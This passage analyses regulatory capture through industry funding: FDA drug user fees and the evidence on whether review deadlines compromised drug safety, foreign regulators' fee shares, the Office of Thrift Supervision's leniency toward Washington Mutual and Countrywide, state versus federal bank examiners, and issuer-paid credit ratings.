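Within a few years, fees paid for a large part of drug review. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars, and its last column shows the tax money the FDA spent on drug review beyond the minimum the fee law required. Figures through 2001 are from the GAO, and those for 2002 are from Berndt and colleagues.

| Fiscal year | Fees | Tax money | Fee share | Tax money above minimum |
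|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 9 | 127 | 7% | 5% |
| 1994 | 40 | 129 | 24% | 5% |
| 1995 | 74 | 140 | 35% | 10% |
| 1996 | 85 | 152 | 36% | 23% |
| 1997 | 84 | 148 | 36% | 18% |
| 1998 | 102 | 152 | 40% | 3% |
| 1999 | 123 | 160 | 43% | 6% |
| 2000 | 147 | 168 | 47% | 9% |
| 2001 | 161 | 163 | 50% | 3% |
| 2002 | 162 | 186 | 47% | – |

By 2008 the share was above half, according to Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008). *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* reports that in fiscal 2025 fees supplied over 70 per cent of the FDA's whole budget for human drugs, which covers more than the reviews in the table. The fee for a full application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $573,500 in 2004. It was $4,048,695 by fiscal 2024, according to *Regulatory efforts to address the access gap for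 foreign new drugs*, a study of drug approval in China.

Relying on fees also made the FDA's budget depend on how many applications companies submitted. From 1998 to 2002 the agency received fewer applications than it had forecast and collected about $57 million less in fees than planned, while its reviewers' workload grew. In 2001 and 2002 it paid some reviewers with fees saved from earlier years.

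### Programmes without fees

FDA officials told GAO that they learned how much tax money had gone to drug review only after each year had ended. If the amount had fallen short of the required minimum, the agency would have lost the fees and had to lay off reviewers, so it spent more than the minimum every year. It exceeded the minimum by the most in 1996 and 1997 because it was determined to meet its first set of goals.

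The first renewal made that extra spending mandatory. In 1997 the FDA had to spend at least $125.9 million in tax money on drug review, and it chose to spend $148.0 million. Congress then made the 1997 spending the new minimum.

Between 1994 and 2001, federal pay rises cost the FDA about $250 million that Congress did not add to its appropriation, more than the roughly $107 million the agency spent above the minimum over nine years. The two problems compounded each other. Managers who needed money for pay couldn't take much from drug review without risking the fees, so they took it from everything else. Most of the increases Congress did approve were for named purposes, such as tobacco and food safety.

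Staff outside drug review fell from 7,736 in 1992 to 6,571 in 2000, while the FDA's total staff hardly changed. Spending on their work rose from $606 million to $782 million, but its share of the agency's spending dropped from 83 to 71 per cent. The FDA inspected fewer medical device makers and did not routinely inspect those with lower-risk products. It also cut back reviews of generic and non-prescription drugs. Drug companies had a stake in the FDA's whole appropriation, but these programmes still shrank.

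In 2002 Congress eased the rule, and the FDA no longer had to overspend as a precaution. It could now spend up to 5 per cent less than the minimum, but if the shortfall exceeded 3 per cent, it had to reduce later fees by the excess. With a minimum of $100 million, for example, spending $96 million would reduce future fees by $1 million.

### The renewals of 1997 and 2002

In November 1997 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act, which ended the lapse in the fee law by renewing the fees for five years. The act also made wider changes to FDA law and allowed application fees to rise and fall with the workload.

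In return the FDA promised that by 2002 it would act on 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months instead of twelve. It also promised to talk to companies more, and accepted deadlines for dealing with them long before they applied. It would answer a meeting request within 14 days, hold the most important meetings within 60 days and others within 75, and write up the minutes within 30. When a company asked it to assess a trial's design, it would reply within 45 days.

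These promises meant a lot of work. In fiscal 2001 the FDA reviewed 101 applications for new drugs and biologics, but it also handled 1,471 meeting requests and scheduled 1,361 meetings, according to GAO. Officials said the new goals and shorter deadlines created a workload that drove reviewers out and left little time for training. Most of the scientific occupations involved in drug review lost staff at a higher rate than the same occupations in other federal health agencies.

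The meetings make it harder to interpret the FDA's approval rate. Olson found that the rate had already risen from about 66 per cent before the fee law to about 80 per cent for applications submitted between 1993 and 1995. Advice on trial design could raise it further by strengthening applications or by making it harder for reviewers to reject trials they helped to design.

The second renewal took effect on 1 October 2002. The industry expected to pay about $1.2 billion over five years, up from $700 million under the previous version, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace*. The FDA planned to spend about $71 million of the fees on watching for harm from drugs already on sale, which the earlier laws had not allowed. Industry lobbyists had opposed this use of fees, saying taxpayers should fund a public health task. Olson thought the argument inconsistent,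 because checking a drug before sale protects the public just as much.

Since 2003 the FDA has held meetings with patients, consumer groups and academics during each renewal, but it still negotiates with the industry behind closed doors, as *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* describes. The FDA also keeps promising companies more kinds of meetings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce notes with approval that the draft commitments for 2028 to 2032 would add a meeting about factories three to six months before a company applies, and another after an FDA inspection.

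### Fees for other products

In October 2002 Congress extended the same model to medical devices, one of the programmes that had lost staff while drug review grew. The Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act let the FDA charge device makers for reviews in exchange for performance goals. In 2012 Congress added fees for generic drugs and for biosimilars, which are close copies of biologic medicines. Generic makers had refused to pay in 1992 but accepted fees after the backlog of their applications grew long again.

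Each new fee law made the FDA dependent on another group of companies. Drug fees covered about 13 per cent of the agency's spending in fiscal 2000. By January 2026, the industries it regulates were paying for nearly half of its budget, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026).

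## 2004–2022: the dispute over whether fees and deadlines cost safety

In September 2004 the drug company Merck stopped selling Vioxx, a popular arthritis painkiller, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA had approved Vioxx in 1999, when the law let the agency spend drug company fees on reviewing new medicines but not on monitoring medicines already on sale for harm.

In the 2002 renewal, Congress loosened the ban on spending fees to monitor drugs after approval. According to GAO, the FDA could now use fees to monitor a drug for two years after approval, or three if the drug needed precautions beyond an ordinary label. The vast majority of known side effects had come to light within two or three years of a drug's launch. The rule covered only drugs approved under the 2002 law, which excluded Vioxx, a drug Merck had been selling for five years by 2004.

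In 2007 Congress renewed the fees again in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The act removed the time limits, so the FDA could spend fees on a drug's safety for as long as it was on sale, and added $225 million in fees over five years for that work. It also let the FDA order a company to run a study after approval or change a label, which the agency previously had to negotiate. For riskier drugs, the FDA could demand a formal safety plan, which might include enrolling patients in a central registry, Psychiatric Times noted.

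The act's effect is unclear. A later study of 560 drugs, reported in AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, found no significant change in the time between a drug's approval and the FDA's first safety action, although some actions came earlier. FDA staff wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 88 per cent of the studies the agency had required were on schedule in fiscal 2015. The agency admitted that it had never fined a company for failing to follow up, according to The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health site.

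The 2007 act dealt with what happened after approval and left the review deadlines in place. Critics suspected that the deadlines were leading the FDA to approve dangerous drugs.

### Counting withdrawals before and after 1992

The simplest test is to compare drugs approved before and after the fee law. GAO did this in 2002 for drugs whose active ingredient was new to the American market. For safety reasons, companies later withdrew 6 of the 193 drugs that the FDA approved from 1985 to 1992 (3.1 per cent) and 9 of the 259 it approved from 1993 to 2000 (3.5 per cent). At the old rate, they would have withdrawn 8 from the second group, one fewer than they did.

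GAO also split the years into blocks of four, which made the change look much larger:

| Year of approval | Later withdrawn for safety |
|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | 4.39% |
| 1989–1992 | 1.96% |
| 1993–1996 | 1.56% |
| 1997–2000 | 5.34% |

The last two percentages correspond to 2 drugs out of 128 and 7 out of 131. If each of those nine withdrawals had an even chance of falling in either period, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18 per cent of the time. The withdrawal rate was also above 4 per cent in the late 1980s, when companies paid no fees. FDA officials told GAO that the eight-year comparison showed no real increase and that small numbers distorted the four-year one. GAO agreed that the numbers were small but stood by both comparisons.

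The figures are also biased in the other direction, because drugs approved in 2000 had been on sale for only a year or two when GAO counted, and some withdrawals were still to come. Vioxx alone would raise the last figure from 7 drugs to 8, or 6.1 per cent. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injury, cites a study in which only half of all new black-box warnings, the most serious caution the FDA puts on a label, came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

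Withdrawals are a rough measure of safety because they depend on what else doctors can prescribe. Patients taking the diabetes drug Rezulin died of liver failure, but it stayed on the market until the FDA had approved safer drugs with similar benefits. The antibiotic Raxar was withdrawn after relatively few reports of harm because alternatives were easy to get. FDA officials pointed out that the United States was the first market for 49 per cent of the new drugs it approved from 1996 to 1998. Problems that might once have appeared first in patients abroad were now more likely to appear first in Americans. Faster approval can therefore expose a country's patients to more risk even if the agency does not lower its standards.

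Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues repeated the before-and-after comparison in *Health Affairs* in 2014 with a much larger group, 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009. They counted new black-box warnings as well as withdrawals. After up to sixteen years on sale, 26.7 per 100 drugs approved since the fee law had received a new warning or left the market, about a quarter more than the 21.2 per 100 approved earlier. Sample size is much less of a problem here. But the FDA gained the power to order label changes in 2007, and monitoring improved over these decades, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the additional warnings reflect more dangerous drugs or a more watchful agency.

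### Approvals just before the deadline

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a different kind of test in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, comparing drugs approved under the same law by when in the review they were approved. Drugs approved in the two months before a goal date had four to five times the rate of later withdrawals or serious safety warnings, according to Relias Media's *News Briefs*. These drugs included the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, the cholesterol drug Baycol, and Rezulin. GAO's list of withdrawn drugs gives approval times of 6.0 months for Rezulin and 12.0 months for Baycol.

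KFF Health News noted in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* that no law requires the FDA to meet the deadlines. The pressure to meet them comes from the fees expiring every five years.

FDA officials disputed the 2008 analysis. Carpenter returned to the question with a longer run of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). He and three other political scientists first checked whether deadlines changed the timing of approvals. For 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated how likely the FDA was, in each month of a review, to approve a drug still waiting, relative to a baseline. For priority drugs with a six-month goal, the ratio was 2.1 in month four, 17.5 in month six and 1.5 in month eight. For standard drugs with a twelve-month goal, it was 11.7 in month twelve and 1.5 in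 month fourteen. When the goal moved to ten months, the peak moved to month ten, although the drop after it was not statistically significant. Reviews before the fee law show no such peaks.

So the deadlines clearly affected the timing, but the cut-off was less sharp than the FDA's incentives would suggest. For priority drugs, the ratio was still 11.1 in month seven, after the goal date had passed.

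Next they asked what happened to the drugs afterwards, using 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. In simplified form, their model for black-box warnings and withdrawals is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·n + controls

where p is the probability that a drug later has the problem, and n is 1 if the FDA approved it in the two months before its goal date and 0 otherwise. The controls are the disease the drug treats, its priority status, the year of submission, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's record of past approvals. The number e raised to the power b is an odds ratio, which shows how much higher the odds of trouble are for a drug approved near the deadline.

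Drugs approved near the deadline had higher odds than other drugs of receiving a new black-box warning (odds ratio 3.27) and of being withdrawn for safety reasons (odds ratio 6.92). If 5 per cent of other drugs get a new warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 implies a risk of about 15 per cent for drugs approved near the deadline. The FDA and companies also issued roughly 70 per cent more safety alerts about these drugs. Companies discontinued particular dosage forms of them somewhat more often too, but that difference could be due to chance.

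These estimates are imprecise because withdrawals are rare. The published standard errors imply a 95 per cent interval for the withdrawal ratio of about 1.5 to 32, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest to a very large increase in risk.

The economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, one of whom was lead author on the FDA's 2008 reply, then wrote in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study's data contained several clear errors and that its analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After cleaning the data and adding controls, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA had an interest in that conclusion, as Carpenter had in defending his earlier one. With so few withdrawals in the sample, a statistically insignificant result also falls well short of showing that there is no risk.

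Downing and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2017) studied 222 drugs and biologics approved from 2001 to 2010, most of them too recent to have been part of the earlier debate. About a third later had a withdrawal, a new black-box warning or an FDA safety communication. Products approved close to the deadline had about 1.9 times as many of these events as the others. That ratio is smaller than Carpenter's, and the study counts a broader and milder set of problems, but it also links approvals near the deadline to more safety problems. It is the best reason to think the association is more than an accident of one dataset.

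### Haste or harder cases

Drugs approved just before a deadline can have more safety problems than other drugs even if reviewers did not rush. Suppose the FDA receives 100 applications that it will eventually approve. Sixty are straightforward, and 2 per cent of those drugs will cause safety problems. Forty are doubtful, and 10 per cent of those will. Reviewers finish the straightforward applications by month nine and use all the time allowed for the doubtful ones. Safety problems will then be five times as common among the drugs approved near the deadline, but they would have been just as common in those drugs without a deadline.

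Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that drugs approved near the deadline were riskier to begin with. They matched these drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, and also compared them with drugs approved at the same point in a review before 1992. Both checks supported their result. But matching can account only for what researchers can observe, and a reviewer's private doubts about a liver test, which would delay a decision, do not appear in the data. The comparison with earlier years does not settle the question either, because a doubtful application before 1992 might have taken twenty months or more and so would not have been among the approvals at month twelve.

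Another of Downing's results suggests that the difficulty of evaluating a product explains part of the pattern. Products that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many later safety events as the rest. If speed itself were dangerous, they should have had the most. They seem to have been clear cases that reviewers could approve quickly with confidence.

Carpenter and colleagues also drew on some direct evidence of haste, a 2003 survey of FDA staff by the inspector general of the agency's parent department. Staff worried that they had too little time to review and debate applications, particularly at the end, when the FDA consults its outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. The inspectors described a "rush to finalize drug labels". A label tells doctors who should not take a drug and what to watch for, so a poor one can make a manageable risk serious.

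Carpenter's group found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed in earlier years. There was weaker evidence that drugs approved close to the goal date were also less likely to go before a committee, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of two models. In a sample of 26 meetings on new drugs in 2008, committees discussed the label every time, and only twice in passing. A drug that skipped a committee therefore missed an outside review of its warnings.

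Haste and difficulty can also work together, since a doubtful application is the one most likely to benefit from another two months of review. The deadline association probably reflects both real harm from late-stage rushing and the kind of drug that takes longest to review, but none of these studies can show how much each contributes. Comparing busy and quiet months within the same review division would be a stronger test. If drugs from months with many applications due turned out worse than drugs from months with few, the difficulty of the drugs would be a poor explanation.

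Carpenter said in *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2008) that other mechanisms might balance speed and rigour better than deadlines, though he did not conclude that the FDA should drop them. He and his co-authors argued that more staff with less emphasis on deadlines would be equally efficient, which fits his earlier finding that extra reviewers shortened approval times whoever paid for them. In March and April 2008, around the time the first study appeared, the FDA began to relax its adherence to its deadlines.

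### Comparing the harm with the benefit

Counting withdrawals misses the harm done by drugs that stay on the market. In 2008 Mary Olson, who also found that the fee law had a large effect on approval times, studied reports of serious side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. She found more of these reports for drugs that had been reviewed faster. Her measure captures more of the harm, but doctors and companies report side effects unevenly. A widely prescribed drug will generate more reports than an obscure one with the same risk, and publicity also increases reporting. Carpenter and colleagues warned of the same weakness in their own figures, which linked each safety withdrawal with tens of thousands of additional reports of death. They declined to treat those reports as deaths caused by deadlines.

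Faster approval also helps people. In a 2008 article in the *Journal of Public Economics*, Philipson, Berndt and two colleagues compared the gains and losses. They estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market because of the fee laws, and used the drugs' sales to value the extra months. They estimated that companies and patients together gained between $14 billion and $31 billion, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years at $100,000 each. To measure the harm, they looked at drugs that were submitted under the first two fee laws and that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. They estimated that these drugs caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years, which is about 84,000 fewer than the smallest estimated gain.

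That result is a useful check on counts of withdrawn drugs such as Carpenter's, which leave out cancer patients who would have died waiting for a treatment. But the gain in life-years is converted from a dollar estimate based on what people paid, and sales are a poor guide to benefit when buyers do not know a drug is dangerous. Before Vioxx's risks were public, heavy spending on it would have looked like a large benefit to patients. The estimate of loss, described as an upper limit, also excludes drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. The net gain is probably real for drugs that treat serious illness and have no substitute. It is much less certain for the tenth drug in a class, because reaching the market six months sooner earns the company a great deal but helps patients little.

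### What reviewers said

Critics believed that the fee programme had changed more than the timing of the FDA's decisions. Some of their evidence came from a 1998 survey of the agency's physician reviewers by the consumer group Public Citizen. *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate* (Lurie, 2002) reported that these reviewers had opposed the approval of 27 drugs which the agency approved in the three years before the survey.

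Scientists disagree about borderline drugs, and managers are sometimes right to overrule a reviewer, so a count of 27 means little without a figure for how often reviewers were overruled before 1992. Public Citizen was also campaigning against the fee law. The inspector general's survey is better evidence because it came from a government auditor who was not campaigning, but it was also taken after the fees began. Both surveys show that the review process was strained, but they cannot show that industry money caused the strain, because tighter deadlines and a heavier workload would have produced the same complaints.

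### Negotiated goals and looser evidence

*From FDA to MHRA* (Demasi, 2022), an investigation for the medical journal *BMJ*, reported the broader charge that drug companies have captured the regulators they fund. Courtney Davis, a sociologist at King's College London, told Demasi that the American system is "the worst kind of arrangement" because companies help to decide the FDA's goals at each renewal. On Davis's argument, if those goals are mostly about speed, managers will focus on speed even for drugs with little medical importance, without anyone making a corrupt decision.

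An analysis by Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach in *Medical Care* (2022), which Demasi cites, covered three decades of the fee laws and linked reliance on industry fees to a decline in the standard of evidence for approval. The decline itself is well documented. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim reported in *JAMA* in 2020 that at least two main clinical trials supported 80.6 per cent of new approvals in 1995–97, but only 52.8 per cent in 2015–17. A second trial reduces the risk that a useless drug will look effective by chance. If that risk is 2.5 per cent in one trial, the risk of it happening in two independent trials is about 0.06 per cent.

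It is harder to say whether the fees caused the decline. Congress changed the law in 1997 so that one good trial with confirmatory evidence could be enough. Drugs for cancer and rare diseases have also become a larger share of approvals, and companies often cannot recruit enough patients for two trials. Rare-disease drugs are exempt from the application fee, so companies often pay least in the part of the market where thin evidence is most common.

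The fee law still had a role in the 1997 change, because Congress made the change in the same act that renewed the fees. In 2012, Congress used that year's renewal to create a new fast track for "breakthrough" drugs. A law that must pass every five years gives companies, patient groups and legislators a regular chance to amend the rest of the FDA's rules. This seems a more plausible way for fees to lead to weaker evidence than reviewers approving drugs to please the companies that pay the fees.

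Another route is accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for its effect on a laboratory measure that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. In 2021 the FDA used it to approve aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that lowers a protein in the brain, after its advisory committee voted against approval. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, resigned from the committee in protest. He told Demasi that a follow-up trial should be under way by the time the FDA grants such an approval. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that.

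Accelerated approval and deadlines are easy to confuse. Demasi writes that accelerated processes have led to more withdrawals and black-box warnings, but a 2008 study she cites as evidence compared drugs approved near a deadline with drugs approved at other times. On accelerated approval itself, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites a finding that drugs approved this way were 3.5 times as likely to get a black-box warning later. This does not show that the agency was wrong to approve them, because it deliberately accepts more uncertainty about such drugs.

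Demasi also describes a revolving door between the FDA and the industry. Nine of the ten commissioners who served between 2006 and 2019 later took roles linked with drug companies. More than a quarter of the FDA employees who approved cancer and blood drugs from 2001 to 2010 left to work or consult for the industry. In a study of FDA committees over fifteen years, outside advisers with a financial interest only in the company seeking approval were more likely to vote for its product. Ties like these would exist at a tax-funded agency too.

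### Regulators in other countries

If fees weaken a regulator's judgement, the agencies that depend most on fees should be the most lenient. Demasi asked six regulators for their figures.

| Regulator | Budget from industry | Decisions that were approvals | New drugs approved by a faster route, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 50.5% | 83% | 16% |
| United States | 65% | 69% for drugs, 29% for biologics | 68% |
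| Japan | 85% | not disclosed | 26% |
| United Kingdom | 86% | 98.5% | 36% |
| European Union | 89% | 88% | 50% |
| Australia | 96% | 94% | 20% |

For the United States and Canada the first column covers the human drugs budget only.

The three regulators with the highest fee shares approve a larger proportion of applications than Canada and the United States, but Canada, with the lowest fee share, approves a larger proportion than the FDA. The use of faster routes, shown in the last column, does not support the theory. Australia's regulator gets almost its whole budget from industry but uses faster routes for only a fifth of its approvals, while the FDA, with a much lower fee share, uses them for two-thirds.

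Five or six countries are too few for a correlation to mean much, and the approval rates may not be comparable. A company that expects a refusal can withdraw its application, so the refusal is never counted. The six regulators also review different drugs at different times. For example, a company may file in Australia only after the FDA has approved its product, when the risk of refusal is lower. A useful comparison would follow the same drugs, with the same evidence, through all six agencies and record where they disagreed.

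Regulators also differ in how their fees are set. Australia's regulator told Demasi that legislation sets all its fees, and it denied having a conflict of interest. Fees set this way are closer to a fixed tariff than to the FDA's negotiated package of fees and goals. The European agency has review deadlines much like the FDA's, so comparing the two agencies cannot separate the effect of fees from the effect of deadlines.

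We might learn more by following one regulator over time. Industry fees supplied 20 per cent of the European agency's income in 1995, 75 per cent in 2010 and 89 per cent by 2022. In Britain, a House of Commons committee warned in 2005 that the drug regulator could lose sight of public health as it competed for fee income. Such competition is a reasonable concern in Europe, where companies have had some choice of which national agency would assess a drug.

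### Fees, deadlines and outside pressure

The evidence is strongest against the deadlines, weaker against the terms on which companies negotiate, and weakest against the fees. The main comparisons of late approvals with other approvals cover only drugs approved after 1992, when companies were already paying fees, so they cannot show whether the fees had an effect. Carpenter's further check included drugs approved before 1992, but the fees and deadlines began together, so it cannot separate their effects. His 2003 test of whether the source of funding mattered found no clear effect, but it measured approval speed, not safety.

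None of the safety studies compared drugs from companies that paid the application fee with drugs that were exempt from it, although this would have tested the effect of the fees more directly. From fiscal 1997 to 2001, about 22 per cent of applicants paid no application fee, mainly because they were small firms or were developing drugs for rare diseases. Their applications counted towards the same review goals.

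Patients and Congress, as well as companies, pressed the FDA for speed. Accelerated approval grew out of the AIDS epidemic, when patients demanded access to unproven drugs, and Congress repeatedly asked for quicker decisions. Some activists later regretted pushing for faster access. Carpenter and colleagues quote one, from a 2003 history of the FDA, who said "We have arrived in hell" because the agency had released toxic drugs without good evidence that they worked. A fully tax-funded FDA would have faced pressure from the same patients and many of the same legislators. It would probably also have had deadlines, since Congress sets them for agencies that collect no fees.

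If the FDA had been funded by taxes, companies would not have had a negotiation every five years in which they could make their money depend on the agency's goals. Davis would prefer general taxation or a levy on drug companies. A levy would keep the industry's money but end its part in the negotiations, which answers her complaint about who sets the priorities. It would not by itself give reviewers more time with a doubtful application in the last month before a deadline. That would require more reviewers, or a deadline that the FDA could miss for a good reason without putting its staff's salaries at risk.

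## 2007–2013: bank supervisors, credit raters and auditors who depended on the firms they judged

An American bank, unlike a drug company, can change its regulator by switching its charter, the licence under which it operates. In 2007 it could choose a national charter under the OCC, a state charter, or a thrift charter under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Thrifts are savings institutions that mainly make home loans.

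The OTS received no appropriations from Congress. According to one of its annual reports, periodic assessments on thrifts funded its budget. A thrift that changed its charter would pay a different supervisor instead.

### Countrywide and Washington Mutual

Countrywide Financial, a large California mortgage lender, owned a national bank. The OCC supervised the bank, and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* reported that Countrywide planned to move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter, seeking a simpler and "what some say is a more tolerant" regulatory structure. Countrywide's stated reason, in National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*, was that it would be better placed to grow with a single primary regulator, since the OTS would oversee both the bank and its parent. The OTS announced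 its approval on 5 March 2007 in *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007), and the bank was due to start operating as a thrift a week later.

Countrywide's reason is plausible, because dealing with one supervisor saves a company work. "Some say" is thin evidence of a search for leniency.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had to recruit the firms it supervised, which gave it a reason to seem easy to deal with. In the agency's *Annual Report 2007* (2007), director John Reich wrote that staff were attending banking conferences with a new information booth and talking to executives about "the value of the thrift charter". He hoped readers would see the OTS as "a responsive and expert regulator".

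The OTS's largest payer was Washington Mutual, a Seattle thrift with more than $300 billion in assets by 2007. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee's report, found that Washington Mutual paid the OTS at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue. The OTS oversaw about 765 thrifts in 2009, so Washington Mutual had been paying more than 100 times the average of the others. If each OTS employee cost $150,000 a year, Washington Mutual's fees would have covered 200 jobs. At the same rate, roughly $100 for every $1 million of assets, Countrywide's arrival would have brought the agency about $9 million a year.

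OTS examiners found problems at Washington Mutual. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the bank promised to correct them but didn't, and the OTS took no enforcement action until the bank began losing billions of dollars. The OTS also resisted and at times impeded examinations by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and so had its own money at risk.

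Washington Mutual's failure in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. IndyMac, a big California thrift also supervised by the OTS, had failed in July. According to the agency's annual report, the three largest thrifts in the country were Washington Mutual, World Savings and Countrywide, all in the OTS's western region. By the end of 2008, other banks had taken over all three or their parent companies.

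The assessments gave the OTS a motive to be lenient, but that doesn't prove they caused the leniency. House prices were rising, the loans looked profitable, and many officials at the time believed in light regulation. Banks under other supervisors also failed or needed rescue. But the Senate subcommittee's account makes it harder to explain the leniency as a failure to notice the problems, because the OTS's own examiners had reported them.

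Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010. In July 2011 the OCC and the FDIC took over its supervision of thrifts. *The death of a regulator*, a study of the handover, found that supervision of former OTS banks became stricter. These banks increased their small business lending by roughly 10 per cent, even though stricter supervision can reduce lending by making banks admit losses, which leaves them less capital to lend against. The increase was concentrated in well-capitalised banks, and a move out of mortgages after the crisis cannot fully explain it. Stricter examiners may have pushed managers to assess loans better.

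The OCC also depends on assessments from the banks it supervises, yet it was stricter with former OTS banks than the OTS had been. Dependence on assessments therefore cannot by itself explain the OTS's leniency. The number of thrifts had been falling since the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, so the OTS had to attract new ones or shrink, which made losing a large thrift more damaging to the agency.

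### State and federal examiners at the same bank

Lenient and strict supervisors are hard to compare when banks can choose between them, because the riskiest banks may choose the most lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by studying state-chartered banks. State and federal examiners alternate at these banks on a schedule set by law, so a bank expecting a bad year cannot choose the more lenient examiner.

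Examiners score each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, loan quality, management and other measures. Agarwal and colleagues compared the scores that state and federal examiners gave the same bank under the same rules. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at banks with less than $10 billion in assets and scores of 3 or better, which state and federal examiners examined alternately every 12 or 18 months. Amit Seru, one of the four economists, said the results also held when they included banks scoring 4 or 5. The study left out national banks because only the OCC examines them.

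Federal examiners lowered banks' scores almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then reversed part of the difference by raising scores more often. Banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits under federal examiners, which suggests the scores changed what banks did or admitted.

A tougher score is not necessarily more accurate, and the evidence on accuracy is weaker because it compares states with one another instead of following the same bank. The 2012 working paper found that bank failures and problem banks were more common in states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal examiners.

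State banks pay assessments to their state supervisor, while the FDIC and the Federal Reserve did not bill them for these examinations. The difference in toughness is therefore what critics of industry funding would predict, but state and federal examiners differ in many other ways. A state official may worry more about the local economy if a bank stops lending, and may have a smaller staff. The 2012 version gave capture and the characteristics of supervisory staff as partial explanations. The published version put more weight on local economic conditions and, to some extent, on resources, and found no support for self-interest, such as officials hoping for bank jobs. The study shows that two sets of examiners applied the same rules inconsistently, but it does not isolate the effect of fees.

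To test whether a larger assessment leads to a gentler examination, researchers would need banks that differ in what they pay and in little else. Such banks are hard to find because assessments rise with a bank's assets, and large banks are also more complicated and have more political influence. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) examined the link between a bank regulator's funding and its incentives, but a journal article, *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, still cited it as a working paper in a version dated 2017. There is therefore less published evidence on this question than on the gap between state and federal examiners.

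### Ratings that borrowers pay for

A credit rating is a private company's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. For decades, rating agencies sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Issuers want high ratings, which lower the interest they have to offer, and they can take their business to another agency.

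Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the four-year gap to test whether the change raised ratings. For each bond that S&P rated, they took Moody's rating of the same bond as a benchmark. If s is S&P's average rating on a numerical scale where higher is safer, and m is Moody's, the effect of the switch is

(s after − m after) − (s before − m before)

Suppose S&P's ratings averaged 14.0 and Moody's 14.3 before 1974, and both averaged 14.5 afterwards. S&P's ratings rose by 0.5, but Moody's rose by 0.2 without any change in who paid, so the estimated effect of the change in who paid S&P is 0.3. Subtracting Moody's increase removes the effect of changes in the economy or bond quality that would have affected both agencies' ratings.

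While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because S&P could expect a larger fee or the bond was of lower credit quality. This is the strongest evidence that the conflict affected ratings, since a general change in S&P's methods should have raised its other ratings too.

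Higher ratings may still be more accurate, because an issuer that hires an agency can give it private information, some of which will be good news. After agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies that charged investors, which supports this explanation. Issuers may have both supplied useful information and received the benefit of the doubt.

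Research on later ratings gives more reason for suspicion. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study of pollution auditing, summarises two examples from finance. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one, and found a wider difference where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt, and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team issuing new ones.

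By the financial crisis of 2007–2008, issuers had been paying rating agencies for more than thirty years, so payment alone cannot explain why ratings failed so badly then. Much of the damage came from securities that banks built out of mortgages and other loans. A few investment banks arranged many of these deals, and each could take its next one to a different agency, which gave them more influence over the agencies than a company that issued a bond every few years had. Moody's employees also testified that after the company went public, it encouraged them to focus on revenue and market share.

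Returning to investor payment would not remove the conflict, because an investor who already owns a company's bonds may prefer a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned toward their client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors, who could be expected to check.

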